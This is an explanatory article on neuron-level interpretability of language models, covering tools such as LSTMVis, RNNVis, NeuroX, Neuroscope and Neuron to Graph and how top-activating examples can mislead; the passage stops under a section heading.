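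After 300 days online, around 400 programmers had starred the code on GitHub and more than 95 had made their own copies. Other researchers applied LSTMVis to networks trained on business-process records and to vague language in privacy policies. The Harvard group also added features that users requested, including a display of the network's top predictions under each word. This is evidence of interest in the tool, but little evidence of how often the hypotheses people formed with it were correct.

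### RNNVis: starting from an overview

A user of LSTMVis must start with a phrase. Strobelt and colleagues had tried giving an overview first and details later, but found that projections and summary statistics revealed few readable patterns in large datasets. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, still built their system, RNNVis, around an overview. They objected that drawing a line for each unit would not work for hundreds or thousands of units.

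RNNVis measures how much each word changes each unit on average. If $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the data, the expected response to it is

$$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{t:\, w_t = w} (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

The expected response to a word is a vector containing each unit's average change when the network reads that word. If unit 5 rises by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 on the three occurrences of "for", its expected response to "for" is 0.4. For an LSTM, Ming and colleagues use changes in the cell state. They describe each unit by the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative, so their method, unlike LSTMVis, can detect a unit that responds to a word by decreasing.

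The reason for using changes comes from the way the network makes a prediction. The hidden state starts at zero, so the final state $h_T$ is the sum of all the changes along the way. If the network classifies a text from its final state, the score for class $i$ is $u_i \cdot h_T$, where $u_i$ holds the output weights for that class, and

$$\exp(u_i \cdot h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(u_i \cdot (h_t - h_{t-1})\big)$$

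Each word therefore multiplies the class's unnormalised score by its own factor. This factor still depends on the earlier words, because they affect how much the state changes. Averaging over all occurrences of the word removes that dependence, which makes the measure stable but can hide what a unit does.

RNNVis averages the changes in a cell's value at each word, which can hide a cell that tracks quotations. Suppose the cell's value rises from 0 to 0.99 at an opening quotation mark and falls from 0.99 to 0.01 at the closing one. If the text uses the same mark for both, the average change is (0.99 − 0.98)/2, or 0.005, so the cell would appear not to respond to quotation marks. It wouldn't appear to respond to much else either, since its value hardly changes between the marks. RNNVis can also plot the spread of the changes, where a user might notice the problem. In LSTMVis, selecting a few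 words inside a quotation would be enough to find the cell.

### Grouping words and units together

RNNVis uses the numbers it has for every pair of word and unit to group words and units at the same time, a technique called co-clustering. It groups words that affect similar units, and units that are affected by similar words. Ming and colleagues draw each group of units as a "memory chip", a rectangle with a small square for each unit, and each group of words as a word cloud. Lines between the chips and clouds show the average response and whether it is positive or negative. The system could handle up to 20 groups and 2,000 units.

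They trained an LSTM with two layers of 200 units on the Penn Treebank and asked for ten groups. One word cloud contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained "would", "could", "should" and "will". A third contained a mix of adjectives, determiners and pronouns, though many of these serve a similar function before a noun. Units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

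The most practical result came from a classifier for Yelp reviews, a GRU with 50 units that Ming and colleagues trained on part of a sample of 20,000 short reviews. With two groups, RNNVis separated words like "love" and "awesome" from words like "never" and "not". But "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, although they occurred in the data, so one researcher suspected that the model handled negative reviews less well. The data turned out to have about three positive reviews for every negative one, which counting the labels would also have revealed. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the model, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.91%. They do not say whether they also rebalanced the test reviews, so the two figures may not be comparable.

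In the same classifier, a word's effect can differ greatly from its average depending on context. Ming and colleagues compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with a version with the two halves swapped. The word "though" moved one group of units much further towards negative sentiment in the first sentence, where it follows praise. RNNVis displays this in a separate view that sums the positive and negative values in each group of units at each word of a sentence.

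### Why groups of units

Ming and colleagues found that nearly every word changes the value of almost every unit, and that a unit may respond strongly to a set of words. Listing the words that affect one unit therefore doesn't fully describe the unit or the words. Strobelt and colleagues looked at groups of units because, in their experience, single units in text models seldom meant anything recognisable.

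Searching for several units at once also narrows the results far more than searching for one. Suppose that each of five units is on at 10% of the words in a million-word text. One unit alone matches 100,000 words. If the units were independent, all five would be on together at only about ten words. Real units are not independent, so the number would be higher, but still far below 100,000.

Neither system tests whether the units in a group work together inside the network. In LSTMVis, a unit is selected because it was active during one phrase, and the three units in the "little prince" example could be responding separately to the article, the adjective and the story's subject. RNNVis must assign every unit to a group, and the user chooses the number of groups. Neither research team switched off a set of units to see which predictions changed.

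Two of the LSTMVis researchers later adapted the search to transformers. *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) takes a token chosen by the user and finds the 50 tokens in a reference text whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The search compares all the coordinates at once, so it no longer identifies particular units. The user can restrict it to some of a layer's attention heads, each of which gathers information from other positions in its own way. In one sentence, Hoover and colleagues found no single head in a middle layer of BERT that picked out a verb's direct object, but two heads together did, though imperfectly.

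More recently, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found groups of neurons by splitting a table of MLP activations into two smaller tables. One lists groups of neurons that tend to be active together, with a weight for each neuron, and the other records how strongly each token in the data uses each group. As in LSTMVis, every group comes with the text that activates it, but the user doesn't have to supply a phrase first. The groups for different days of the week shared a core of neurons and differed in a few others. Shafran and colleagues also ran a test missing from the earlier systems by amplifying a group while the model was writing and measuring whether the text moved towards the group's concept. Amplifying these groups moved the text more effectively than amplifying features from sparse autoencoders, the more common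 way of finding such combinations.

Units that are active together are still only correlated. Shilov and colleagues, who found the six neurons behind "an", used ten million prompts to group neurons by how often they mattered for the same predictions, then ran the same removal tests on each group. One group of 32 neurons helps close brackets in Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of at most 128 neurons, they could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. The remaining prompts may depend on computations spread over many more neurons, or on small groups that the method missed.

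## Collecting the text that most activates a neuron: from recurrent units to transformer layers

A user who starts from a phrase, as in LSTMVis, sees only the units active there. Searching a whole dataset for the text that most activates each unit covers every unit. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, called this "top K contexts", after a method in computer vision that collects the images that most activate a unit.

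### Top K contexts

Kádár and colleagues studied a network trained on image captions. It had two recurrent parts, both GRUs, which shared word vectors. One part predicted the next word, and the other predicted a numerical description of the picture from the whole caption.

They fed in each caption word by word and stored the hidden state after every word. Assuming that high activation means importance, they sorted the positions by activation for each unit and listed the last few words up to and including each of the top $K$ positions.

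In the next-word part, one unit's list included "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing", which both have a vehicle followed by a verb of motion. In the picture part, the top 20 three-word contexts for one unit all related to home electronics, such as phones, remotes and camera parts.

A recurrent unit can respond to words that came before the ones listed. Kádár and colleagues found a unit in the picture part of their model that was moderately active on a food and much more active on a second food served with it. In one caption, its activation was modest at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". Someone who saw only "plate with potatoes" would probably call it a food unit.

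In the journal version, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017) dropped the name and chose which units to display using mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation provides about the context. For each network, they listed the top five contexts of the unit most strongly associated with three-word grammatical patterns. They therefore had a stated rule for picking examples, which the 2015 cell pictures lacked, but the rule selects the most extreme unit rather than a typical one.

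### How to score a passage

The list of text that most activates a neuron depends on how the search scores each passage. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) ranked characters by absolute activation, so strongly negative values counted too. One unit in its character-level model seemed to recognise complete words, including "according" inside "accordingly". Across the training text, the correlation between the unit's activation and the model's probability of a space was only 0.08, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the unit predicted a space.

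*Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) scored each sentence by a convolutional unit's average activation over all positions. This can reverse the order that peak activation would give. If a unit's activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0 in one sentence and 3 throughout another, the first sentence ranks higher by peak but lower by average.

Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, also averaged activations over the tokens in each sentence. They searched 82 million sentences and kept the 10,000 that most activated each of 9,216 coordinates of BERT's layer outputs. Some coordinates responded to social media slang, the Olympics or very short sentences. In six of their eight examples, the top sentences averaged fewer than nine words, compared with 18.9 in the dataset. Averaging may partly explain this,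 because a mean over fewer tokens varies more, so short sentences reach extreme values more often.

Oba and colleagues also thought that such a search could stop early. They reported that 96% of the entries in the top-1,000 lists were already fixed after about two million Wikipedia sentences. They had counted how many new sentences entered each list per 100,000 read, so this seems to mean that each batch still replaced about 4% of the list. If the sentences arrive in random order, we would expect each batch to replace about 5% at that point by chance alone. Only about 5% of the final list, after 40 million sentences, would then come from the first two million. The later sentences may well show the same pattern, but most of the passages displayed would be different.

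Real text may also fall far short of a neuron's maximum activation. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) computed artificial inputs that maximised the activation of 924 BERT neurons. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best single word in the vocabulary. They took this as a reason to doubt explanations based on words. But the artificial inputs were not close to any word, so the model would never encounter them in text, and the comparison used isolated words rather than passages.

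### NeuroX: finding neurons for a known property

Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2018) built *NeuroX*, a toolkit that can rank neurons by how informative they are about a given property, such as being a verb. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) explains the method and tests it on LSTM translation and language models.

An automatic tagger first labels each word in 20,000 sentences with its part of speech. The trained network then reads the sentences, and NeuroX records the vector of activations $z$ at each word. A logistic regression classifier learns to predict the label $l$ from $z$:

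$$P(l \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z)}$$

Here $\theta_l$ contains one weight per neuron for label $l$. Training minimises the prediction error plus two penalties, $\lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$. The $\lambda_1$ penalty pushes unhelpful weights to zero, as in OpenAI's sentiment classifier. Alone, it might keep just one of several neurons that carry the same information, so the $\lambda_2$ penalty is added because it tends to spread weight among them.

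NeuroX ranks the neurons for a label by the absolute size of their weights. If four neurons have weights of 2.0, −1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for "verb", the absolute values add up to 4.0, so the first neuron has 50% of the total and the second has 37.5%. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many top neurons it took to reach 25% of the total for each label. It took only a couple for names of months, but several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

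To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10% of neurons and set the rest to zero. They then repeated the test with a classifier trained on only the neurons they had kept. The table shows accuracy in percent for English parts of speech in the translation model.

| Neurons kept | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |

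The ranking identifies the neurons that the original classifier relies on. But a classifier retrained on the bottom 10% still reaches 80.6% accuracy, so much of the information is also available outside the top-ranked neurons, as Donnelly and Roegiest found for sentiment. The 93.5% accuracy is only 1.9 points above the 91.6% achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag. A neuron could therefore rank highly because it helps to identify particular words, even if it doesn't respond to grammar.

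### Ranking neurons by agreement across models

NeuroX can also rank neurons without any labels, using a method from *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). The idea is that models trained separately on the same task will develop similar neurons for whatever matters most to it. Dalvi and colleagues trained three models on different thirds of the data. They scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model:

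$$\text{score}(i,j) = \max_{i' \neq i,\; j'} \rho(M_{ij}, M_{i'j'})$$

$M_{ij}$ is the list of activations of neuron $j$ in model $i$ over a test text, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. As written, the formula has no absolute value, so it could miss a neuron whose counterparts have the opposite sign. The sentiment neuron's sign flipped when Donnelly and Roegiest retrained its network.

Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only half a point. Several of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. Removing neurons in the order of the part-of-speech ranking reduced quality less, so the neurons that best indicate a grammatical property are not necessarily the most important for translation.

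### What NeuroX displays

The NeuroX screen has the source text and its translation at the top left and the ranked neurons on the right. Selecting a neuron shows the words that activate it most and a text coloured by its activation. The user can also set the neuron to zero or to another value and see how the translation changes.

The top ten words for one neuron are nine month names and "presidential". Another neuron's list includes "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", but also "appeal". The coloured text can show responses that a list of the highest activations would leave out. For example, one verb neuron is strongly positive on the present-tense "Supports" and strongly negative on "misappropriated", so its highest activations alone would suggest that it responds only to present-tense verbs.

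Sajjad and colleagues distinguish "neuron search", which looks for neurons that match a given concept, from "concept search", which looks for the concept that matches a given neuron. A neuron page is for concept search. NeuroX's ranking may put a neuron first for the concept of months without showing what else activates it. The neuron's page might show that it also activates on "presidential", but not whether ten other neurons respond to months.

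Neuron search requires someone to think of a property and label examples of it. Oba and colleagues objected that it also requires a new classifier for every combination of property and model component. Researchers still build tools for it, such as *ConceptTracer* (2026), which scores individual neurons against predefined concepts using measures from information theory.

### 160 transformer neurons and 4,000 prefixes

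Geva and colleagues ran a concept search on transformer MLP neurons and asked people to read the results. They used a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters, trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 MLP neurons, for a total of 65,536. They picked ten per layer at random, so their 160 neurons are a fairer sample than examples chosen for being readable.

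Geva and colleagues searched the model's training text because they assumed that the patterns a neuron responds to came from there. They split the text into sentences and computed each neuron's activation for every prefix of every sentence. For example, the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". The model processes text from left to right, so a prefix contains everything that could affect the activation at its last token. For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations.

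For each neuron, one graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes. The students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three prefixes, described each pattern, and labelled it "shallow" if it was a recurring word or phrase or "semantic" if it was a recurring topic. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern.

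A very common word can meet the threshold of three prefixes out of 25 by chance. If 6% of all prefixes end in "the", a random set of 25 will include three or more of them about 19% of the time. For rarer words, such a coincidence is very unlikely. Geva and colleagues did not give the students random sets of prefixes, so it is unclear how many patterns the students would have found in those.

### Several patterns for one neuron

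One fully annotated example is a neuron in layer 5. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", used as a verb ("It requires players to press") or a noun ("Groening told the press"). The annotator also marked four prefixes as related to news, of which three end in "press" and one ends in "news".

Three prefixes fit neither pattern. Two of them end in "switched", but a pattern required at least three prefixes. The annotator did not mark "At the post-match press" as related to news, although it presumably continues with "conference". Another reader could reasonably have counted the patterns differently.

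A neuron's patterns can overlap, so an average of 3.6 patterns does not mean that a typical neuron has 3.6 unrelated meanings. "Ends in 'press'" and "related to news" overlap, and so do the patterns of a layer-6 neuron whose prefixes are about the military and end in "base" or "bases". "Press" and "switched" have no obvious connection, which is closer to what researchers mean by a polysemantic neuron. Geva and colleagues do not report how often a neuron's patterns were unrelated. A page that gave each neuron a single short label would still have left out part of what the students saw in many of these lists.

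### From words to topics

In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, and the prefixes often shared their last word. One layer-1 neuron's prefixes all end in "substitutes", whether the sentence is about art or football. From layer 10 up, semantic patterns were more common. A layer-13 neuron responds to unfinished time ranges such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until", and a layer-16 neuron responds to passages about television shows that have no particular word in common.

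Geva and colleagues checked this trend without annotators on another 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer. For each neuron's top 50 prefixes, they removed the first token, the last token or a random one and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token generally had the largest effect, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. This supports the students' labels, since a neuron that detects a final word should lose most of its activation when that word is removed.

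They also compared the token that each neuron's output weights most promote with the token that followed its top prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In the clearest example, a layer-15 neuron promotes "part", and "part" was the next token after 92% of its top 50 prefixes.

### What 25 prefixes leave out

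On a typical prefix, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active. An average neuron is therefore active on at least a tenth of all prefixes, or more than ten million in this dataset, but the students saw only the 25 that activated it most. The weaker activations may follow other patterns, or no pattern that people would recognise.

The annotation rule also affects how many neurons appear readable. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) took 50 random MLP neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. One annotator read ten top-activating texts for each neuron and assigned the whole neuron to one category. Six neurons responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, eight responded to broader concepts, and 36 had no clear pattern. Gemma-2-2B is newer and has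 gated activations, which may account for some of the difference from the 2020 result. But Geva and colleagues would have counted a neuron with three related prefixes and 22 unrelated ones as having a pattern, while this annotator could easily have placed it among the 36.

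## Neuroscope: one web page for each transformer neuron

Geva and colleagues collected top-activating text for 160 neurons and had graduate students read it. In 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, collected such text for every MLP neuron in a range of models and put it on a website, Neuroscope. Each neuron has its own page with the 20 texts that activated it most, so anyone can look up a neuron without running a model. OpenAI Microscope, a similar site for neurons in image models, inspired Neuroscope.

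### The models and the texts

Neuroscope covers 25 models, according to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023). Four are GPT-2 models of different sizes, three belong to the Pythia family, and the rest are small models that use either the GELU activation function or SoLU, which is meant to make neurons easier to interpret. Nanda trained these small models himself, and some have only one layer.

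Each model read text resembling its own training data, because a neuron can seem to respond to different things in different datasets. Garde and colleagues give these amounts:

| Dataset | Tokens read by each model |
|---|---|
| OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data | 9 billion |
| The Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, papers and code | 2 billion |
| C4 (web pages) and Python code | 1.4 billion and 0.3 billion |

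Sources disagree about the length of the texts. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a paper on a newer neuron viewer, gives 2,048 tokens, while Garde and colleagues give 1,024. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) also gives 1,024, and Nanda built the site. The size of Nanda's *c4-code-tokenized-2b*, a public dataset of C4 and code, also supports the lower figure, if the site used that dataset. It has more than a million rows, and 1.7 billion tokens would fill about 1.7 million rows of 1,024 tokens but only about 830,000 rows of 2,048.

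A page therefore holds 20,480 tokens, or roughly 15,000 English words, shaded according to the neuron's activation. It has little else on it.

### Building the lists

The calculation behind the pages comes down to a few steps:

1. Run the model on one text and compute every neuron's activation at every token.
2. For each neuron, take the highest activation in that text.
3. Compare it with the lowest entry in the neuron's current top 20. If the new value is higher, add the text and drop the lowest entry.
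4. Repeat for every text in the dataset.
5. Store each final list, along with the activations needed to colour its texts.
6. Turn each list into a web page.

The running list keeps the storage manageable. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons, so storing all their activations on 9 billion tokens would take about 330 trillion numbers, or about 660 terabytes at two bytes each. Colouring 20 texts per neuron takes about 755 million numbers, or 1.5 gigabytes.

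This invented example has five texts and two neurons, and lists the top two texts for each neuron instead of the top 20. Each entry gives the text's number and the neuron's highest activation on that text.

| Text | P at each token | P's list so far | Q at each token | Q's list so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. See you on Tuesday | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 1.9 | 1 (1.9) | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1 (0.0) |
| 2. I love the ribbon | 0.0, 0.2, 3.1, 0.0 | 2 (3.1), 1 (1.9) | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1 (0.0), 2 (0.0) |
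| 3. Closed Monday and Tuesday | 0.0, 0.3, 0.0, 1.8 | 2 (3.1), 1 (1.9) | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1 (0.0), 2 (0.0) |
| 4. We love the lace | 0.0, 0.1, 2.8, 0.0 | 2 (3.1), 4 (2.8) | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1 (0.0), 2 (0.0) |
| 5. import numpy as np | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 2 (3.1), 4 (2.8) | 0.0, 0.0, 2.4, 0.0 | 5 (2.4), 1 (0.0) |

P's page would show two texts, both with "the" coloured after "love". P responded to "Tuesday" just as often, but text 4 pushed the last remaining example off the list, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that P responds to "Tuesday" too.

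The lists also don't show how often each neuron is active. P was clearly active in four of the five texts and Q in only one, yet both pages show two texts. Q's second text has no colour and is there only to fill the list.

### Neurons that never fire

If the invented dataset had ended at text 4, Q's whole page would have been blank. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports that large models can have many such neurons. It studies Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters and use ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopaedia articles, code, mathematics and legal documents. These neurons were all in the first half of the network.

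Neuroscope doesn't cover the OPT models. If it did, the page for such a neuron would show 20 arbitrary texts with nothing coloured.

Voita and colleagues could not tell whether these neurons can never fire or only respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in their data. A larger dataset would settle some of the cases. A neuron that fires about once in 100 million tokens has roughly an 80% chance of not firing in 20 million, but it should fire about 90 times in the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText that Neuroscope ran through its GPT-2 models.

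With GELU, a neuron whose weighted sum is always negative could have a misleading page instead of an empty one. Suppose the sum ranges from −4 to −1 across the dataset. GELU turns −1 into about −0.16 and −4 into about −0.0001, so the lowest sums give the highest activations. The top list would then consist of the texts that match the neuron's input weights least.

Voita and colleagues suggest that silent neurons are common in early layers because those layers mostly represent words and short phrases, which are few enough for many of them to have their own neurons in a large model. In the largest OPT model they found 5,351 neurons that each detect one to five particular tokens, usually forms of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". These neurons would have very clear pages, but the pages would not show that more than 80% of them push the prediction away from the tokens that trigger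 them. One that detects "school" promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" while suppressing "school".

Some other OPT neurons switch on and off according to a token's position, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover every position. Someone looking for a shared topic or word in their top texts would find none, because the pattern is in the positions of the coloured tokens.

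### What a consistent pattern shows

People browsing the site can find, for example, that neuron 456 in Nanda's one-layer SoLU model activates on " the" after " love", in what seem to be comments on craft blogs. (The space before each word is part of the token.) Nanda was particularly keen on browsing because it can reveal things nobody predicted.

Nanda takes a pattern shared by the top texts as fairly good evidence that the model represents the property in question and that the neuron responds strongly to it, but not as evidence that the neuron responds to nothing else. He left open whether neurons that seem to have one meaning keep it throughout their activation range or only near the top. Someone who only wants to know what a model represents may not need to settle that question. P's page is useful for that purpose even though it omits Tuesdays, because readers can correctly infer from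 it that the model distinguishes "the" after "love" from other uses of "the". The omission matters much more to someone who wants to explain what P does in the network or predict what will happen if they switch it off.

### Testing a guess by editing text

Nanda recommends using a page to form a guess and then trying to disprove it. To help with this, he wrote an interactive version of Neuroscope, in which the user loads a model, enters text and sees one neuron's activation at each token. The user can delete words, replace them with synonyms or opposites, or insert random tokens. Cutting tokens from the beginning until the activation falls shows how much context the activation depends on.

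The tests should include text that the user expects not to activate the neuron. For neuron 456, the user could try "the" after "hate", "a" after "love", and "love the" in a legal judgment. If the activation stayed high in the judgment, the craft blogs would be incidental, and might appear in the examples because people write "love the" so often in their comments.

A guess about what a neuron responds to can easily be too broad or too narrow. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that seems to respond to cutlery but responds only to forks. A neuron for fiction might look like one for romance novels if most of the fiction in the dataset is romance. Editing the romance passages slightly would probably not reveal the mistake, but testing the neuron on a passage from a detective story would.

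His most detailed example is a hypothetical neuron that activates on the last token of "Eiffel Tower", which is four tokens: "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". The first three are more than enough to identify the name, so the neuron might ignore the third. The table compares this possibility with two simpler guesses, and each column gives the activation on " Tower" under one guess.

| Tokens | Any tower | Exactly "Eiffel Tower" | "E", "iff", any token, " Tower" |
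|---|---|---|---|
| We / saw / the / E / iff / el / Tower | high | high | high |
| E / iff / el / Tower | high | high | high |
| We / saw / the / Willis / Tower | high | low | low |
| We / saw / the / E / iff / in / Tower | high | low | high |

Removing the earlier words makes no difference under any of the guesses. Replacing "Eiffel" with "Willis" shows that "any tower" is too broad. Many people would then call it an Eiffel Tower neuron without trying the last row, which changes one token inside the name and is the only test of whether that guess is too narrow.

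Nanda admits that the example is contrived and that it could be reasonable not to care whether the neuron checks the third token. But similar details can matter more elsewhere, and they are easy to miss when editing whole words. A small change to the text may also change how the model divides it into tokens. For example, "Claire" may be one token with a space before it and two tokens without one. To avoid this, Nanda suggests splitting the text into tokens first and then editing the list of tokens.

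Editing text helps correct a guess about a neuron but is unlikely to reveal a second, unrelated response. Someone who began with "love the" could test dozens of variations on neuron P without typing "Tuesday". For properties that a program can recognise, such as dates or phone numbers, Nanda suggests comparing the program's output with the neuron's activations over a large amount of text. This would also find places where the neuron is active but the property is absent.

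Users of the interactive version must first choose a neuron. *Interactive Layerscope* extends the tool to draw the activations of a whole layer at once, because its developers did not know which neuron to choose. They tried it on the default text from Nanda's tool, a list of powers of 10.

### Neuron to Graph: automating the edits

Editing text by hand is slow, and even the six-layer SoLU model on Neuroscope has 18,432 neurons. Foote and colleagues automated much of the work with Neuron to Graph, a program that starts from a neuron's Neuroscope texts and produces a small diagram of the tokens that activate it and the context required for activation.

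One of their diagrams is for a neuron that activates on "except" after words such as "everyone". The example below follows their steps but uses invented activations.

- **Pruning.** The program finds the token with the highest activation in the text, here "except" at 4.0. It then starts from that token alone and adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half the original. "Except" alone gives 0.6 and "everyone except" gives 2.6, so the program keeps those two words and discards the rest of the text.
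- **Measuring importance.** The program replaces each remaining context token with a meaningless padding token and measures how far the activation falls. If replacing "everyone" lowers it from 2.6 to 0.5, the importance of "everyone" is 1 − 0.5/2.6, or about 0.81. (The formula in the paper has the fraction upside down, which would give important tokens negative scores.)
- **Finding substitutes.** DistilBERT, a small language model, suggests other words that could fill the place of each important token. The program keeps those that leave the activation above half of 2.6. "Everybody" at 2.4 and "nobody" at 1.7 would stay, and "Tuesday" at 0.3 would not.
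- **Building the graph.** The program joins the surviving sequences into a graph that runs backwards from the activating token through the context. Where a position must be filled but the particular token doesn't matter, the graph accepts anything.

The graph can also predict the neuron's activation on new text, which a list of passages cannot do. Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten of a neuron's 20 texts and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. In the table, precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the method predicted. One baseline records only which tokens activated the neuron, and the other also requires the same five preceding tokens.

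| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Token only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Token and five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The graphs had the best balance of precision and recall in every layer, but they did much worse in later layers. Foote and colleagues say this is because later neurons respond to broader ideas, which many different words can express, and need more context. Their program matches exact tokens, so ten texts may not contain enough of the relevant words.

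The test is also easier than it looks, because the ten test texts came from the same top 20 as the others. The scores therefore measure how well a graph predicts a neuron's activation near its maximum. A graph for neuron P built from "love the" could score perfectly even if it missed every occurrence of "Tuesday".

Some of the graphs do reveal details that a person reading the page would probably miss. A neuron in the fifth layer responds to "category: reptiles", but its activation also depends on "idae" appearing earlier, at a distance that can vary, as in the scientific names of animal families. Another neuron has three disconnected graphs, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". The separate graphs make it easy to see that the neuron is polysemantic, provided that all its meanings reach the top 20.

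Building all the graphs took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. Foote and colleagues could then search for neurons by the structure of their graphs. They searched for graphs with the same token as both context and trigger, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences, whatever the words are. This pattern would be hard to recognise from a list of passages with no words in common. They also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs, including one pair split between the second and fifth layers.

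### DeepDecipher: from a word to its neurons

Neuroscope lets a user look up the texts for a neuron, but not the neurons that respond to a given word. Garde and colleagues added that kind of search in 2023 with DeepDecipher, a site that combines Neuroscope's texts with the graphs from Neuron to Graph. For two sizes of GPT-2, it also includes GPT-4's descriptions of what each neuron responds to. Other programs can download the data directly.

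The search finds neurons whose graphs contain a given token, either as a trigger or as context. In the six-layer SoLU model, "the" returns 1,976 neurons, about a tenth of the total, while "he" returns 254, "she" 126 and "dream" four. Garde and colleagues searched for "apple" and found eight neurons. From the graphs, they judged that five were about the company and two about the fruit, with one unclear. The search is useful here because the user can check all eight pages.

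The counts alone are harder to interpret. Garde and colleagues found seven neurons for "hello" and none for "hola", and linked this to the model's training data being filtered for English. But the neuron with the Dutch and Swedish phrases is in a six-layer SoLU model trained on the same dataset, so the dataset clearly contains text in other European languages despite the filtering. A count of zero means only that "hola" is missing from the graphs, each of which came from at most 20 texts. They also found 20 neurons for "love" and three for "hate", and took such counts as a rough measure of how finely the model distinguishes emotions. But people also write "love" in many sentences that have little to do with emotion.

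When Garde and colleagues described DeepDecipher, it had graphs for only one model, and they had done little testing with users. They also acknowledged that the texts, graphs and descriptions all depend on top-activating examples. The three therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to when shown on one page. If the top 20 texts leave out half of what a neuron does, the graph and the description will probably leave it out too.

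### Neuroscope in 2026

Neuroscope has not kept up with newer models, as Gerstner and Schütze noted in February 2026. The 25 Neuroscope models that Garde and colleagues listed in 2023 include no Llama, Gemma or OLMo models, which researchers now often study.

Others have done similar work for some of these. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* accompanies a simple viewer and a dataset of more than 14 million text snippets for Llama-3-8B, or about 30 per neuron. Neuronpedia, which started partly with Neuroscope's data, has the largest current collection. In November 2026 it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

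## One neuron, different meanings in different datasets: the BERT experiment of 2021

The best-known evidence that a neuron page depends on the dataset comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the top-activating sentences for the same neurons from several datasets. Many neurons had a clear theme in each dataset, but the theme changed from one dataset to the next.

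The main example is neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activate it most are about what songs mean, such as "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song 'King of the Hill'?" The top sentences from Wikipedia begin with a date. In one, Everton football club discusses a new stadium, and in another, an RAF pilot rams a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from online novels, someone takes a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

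A researcher who had seen only the Quora questions would probably have called this a song-title neuron, and nothing on the neuron's page would have suggested a problem with that label.

### Which activations they studied

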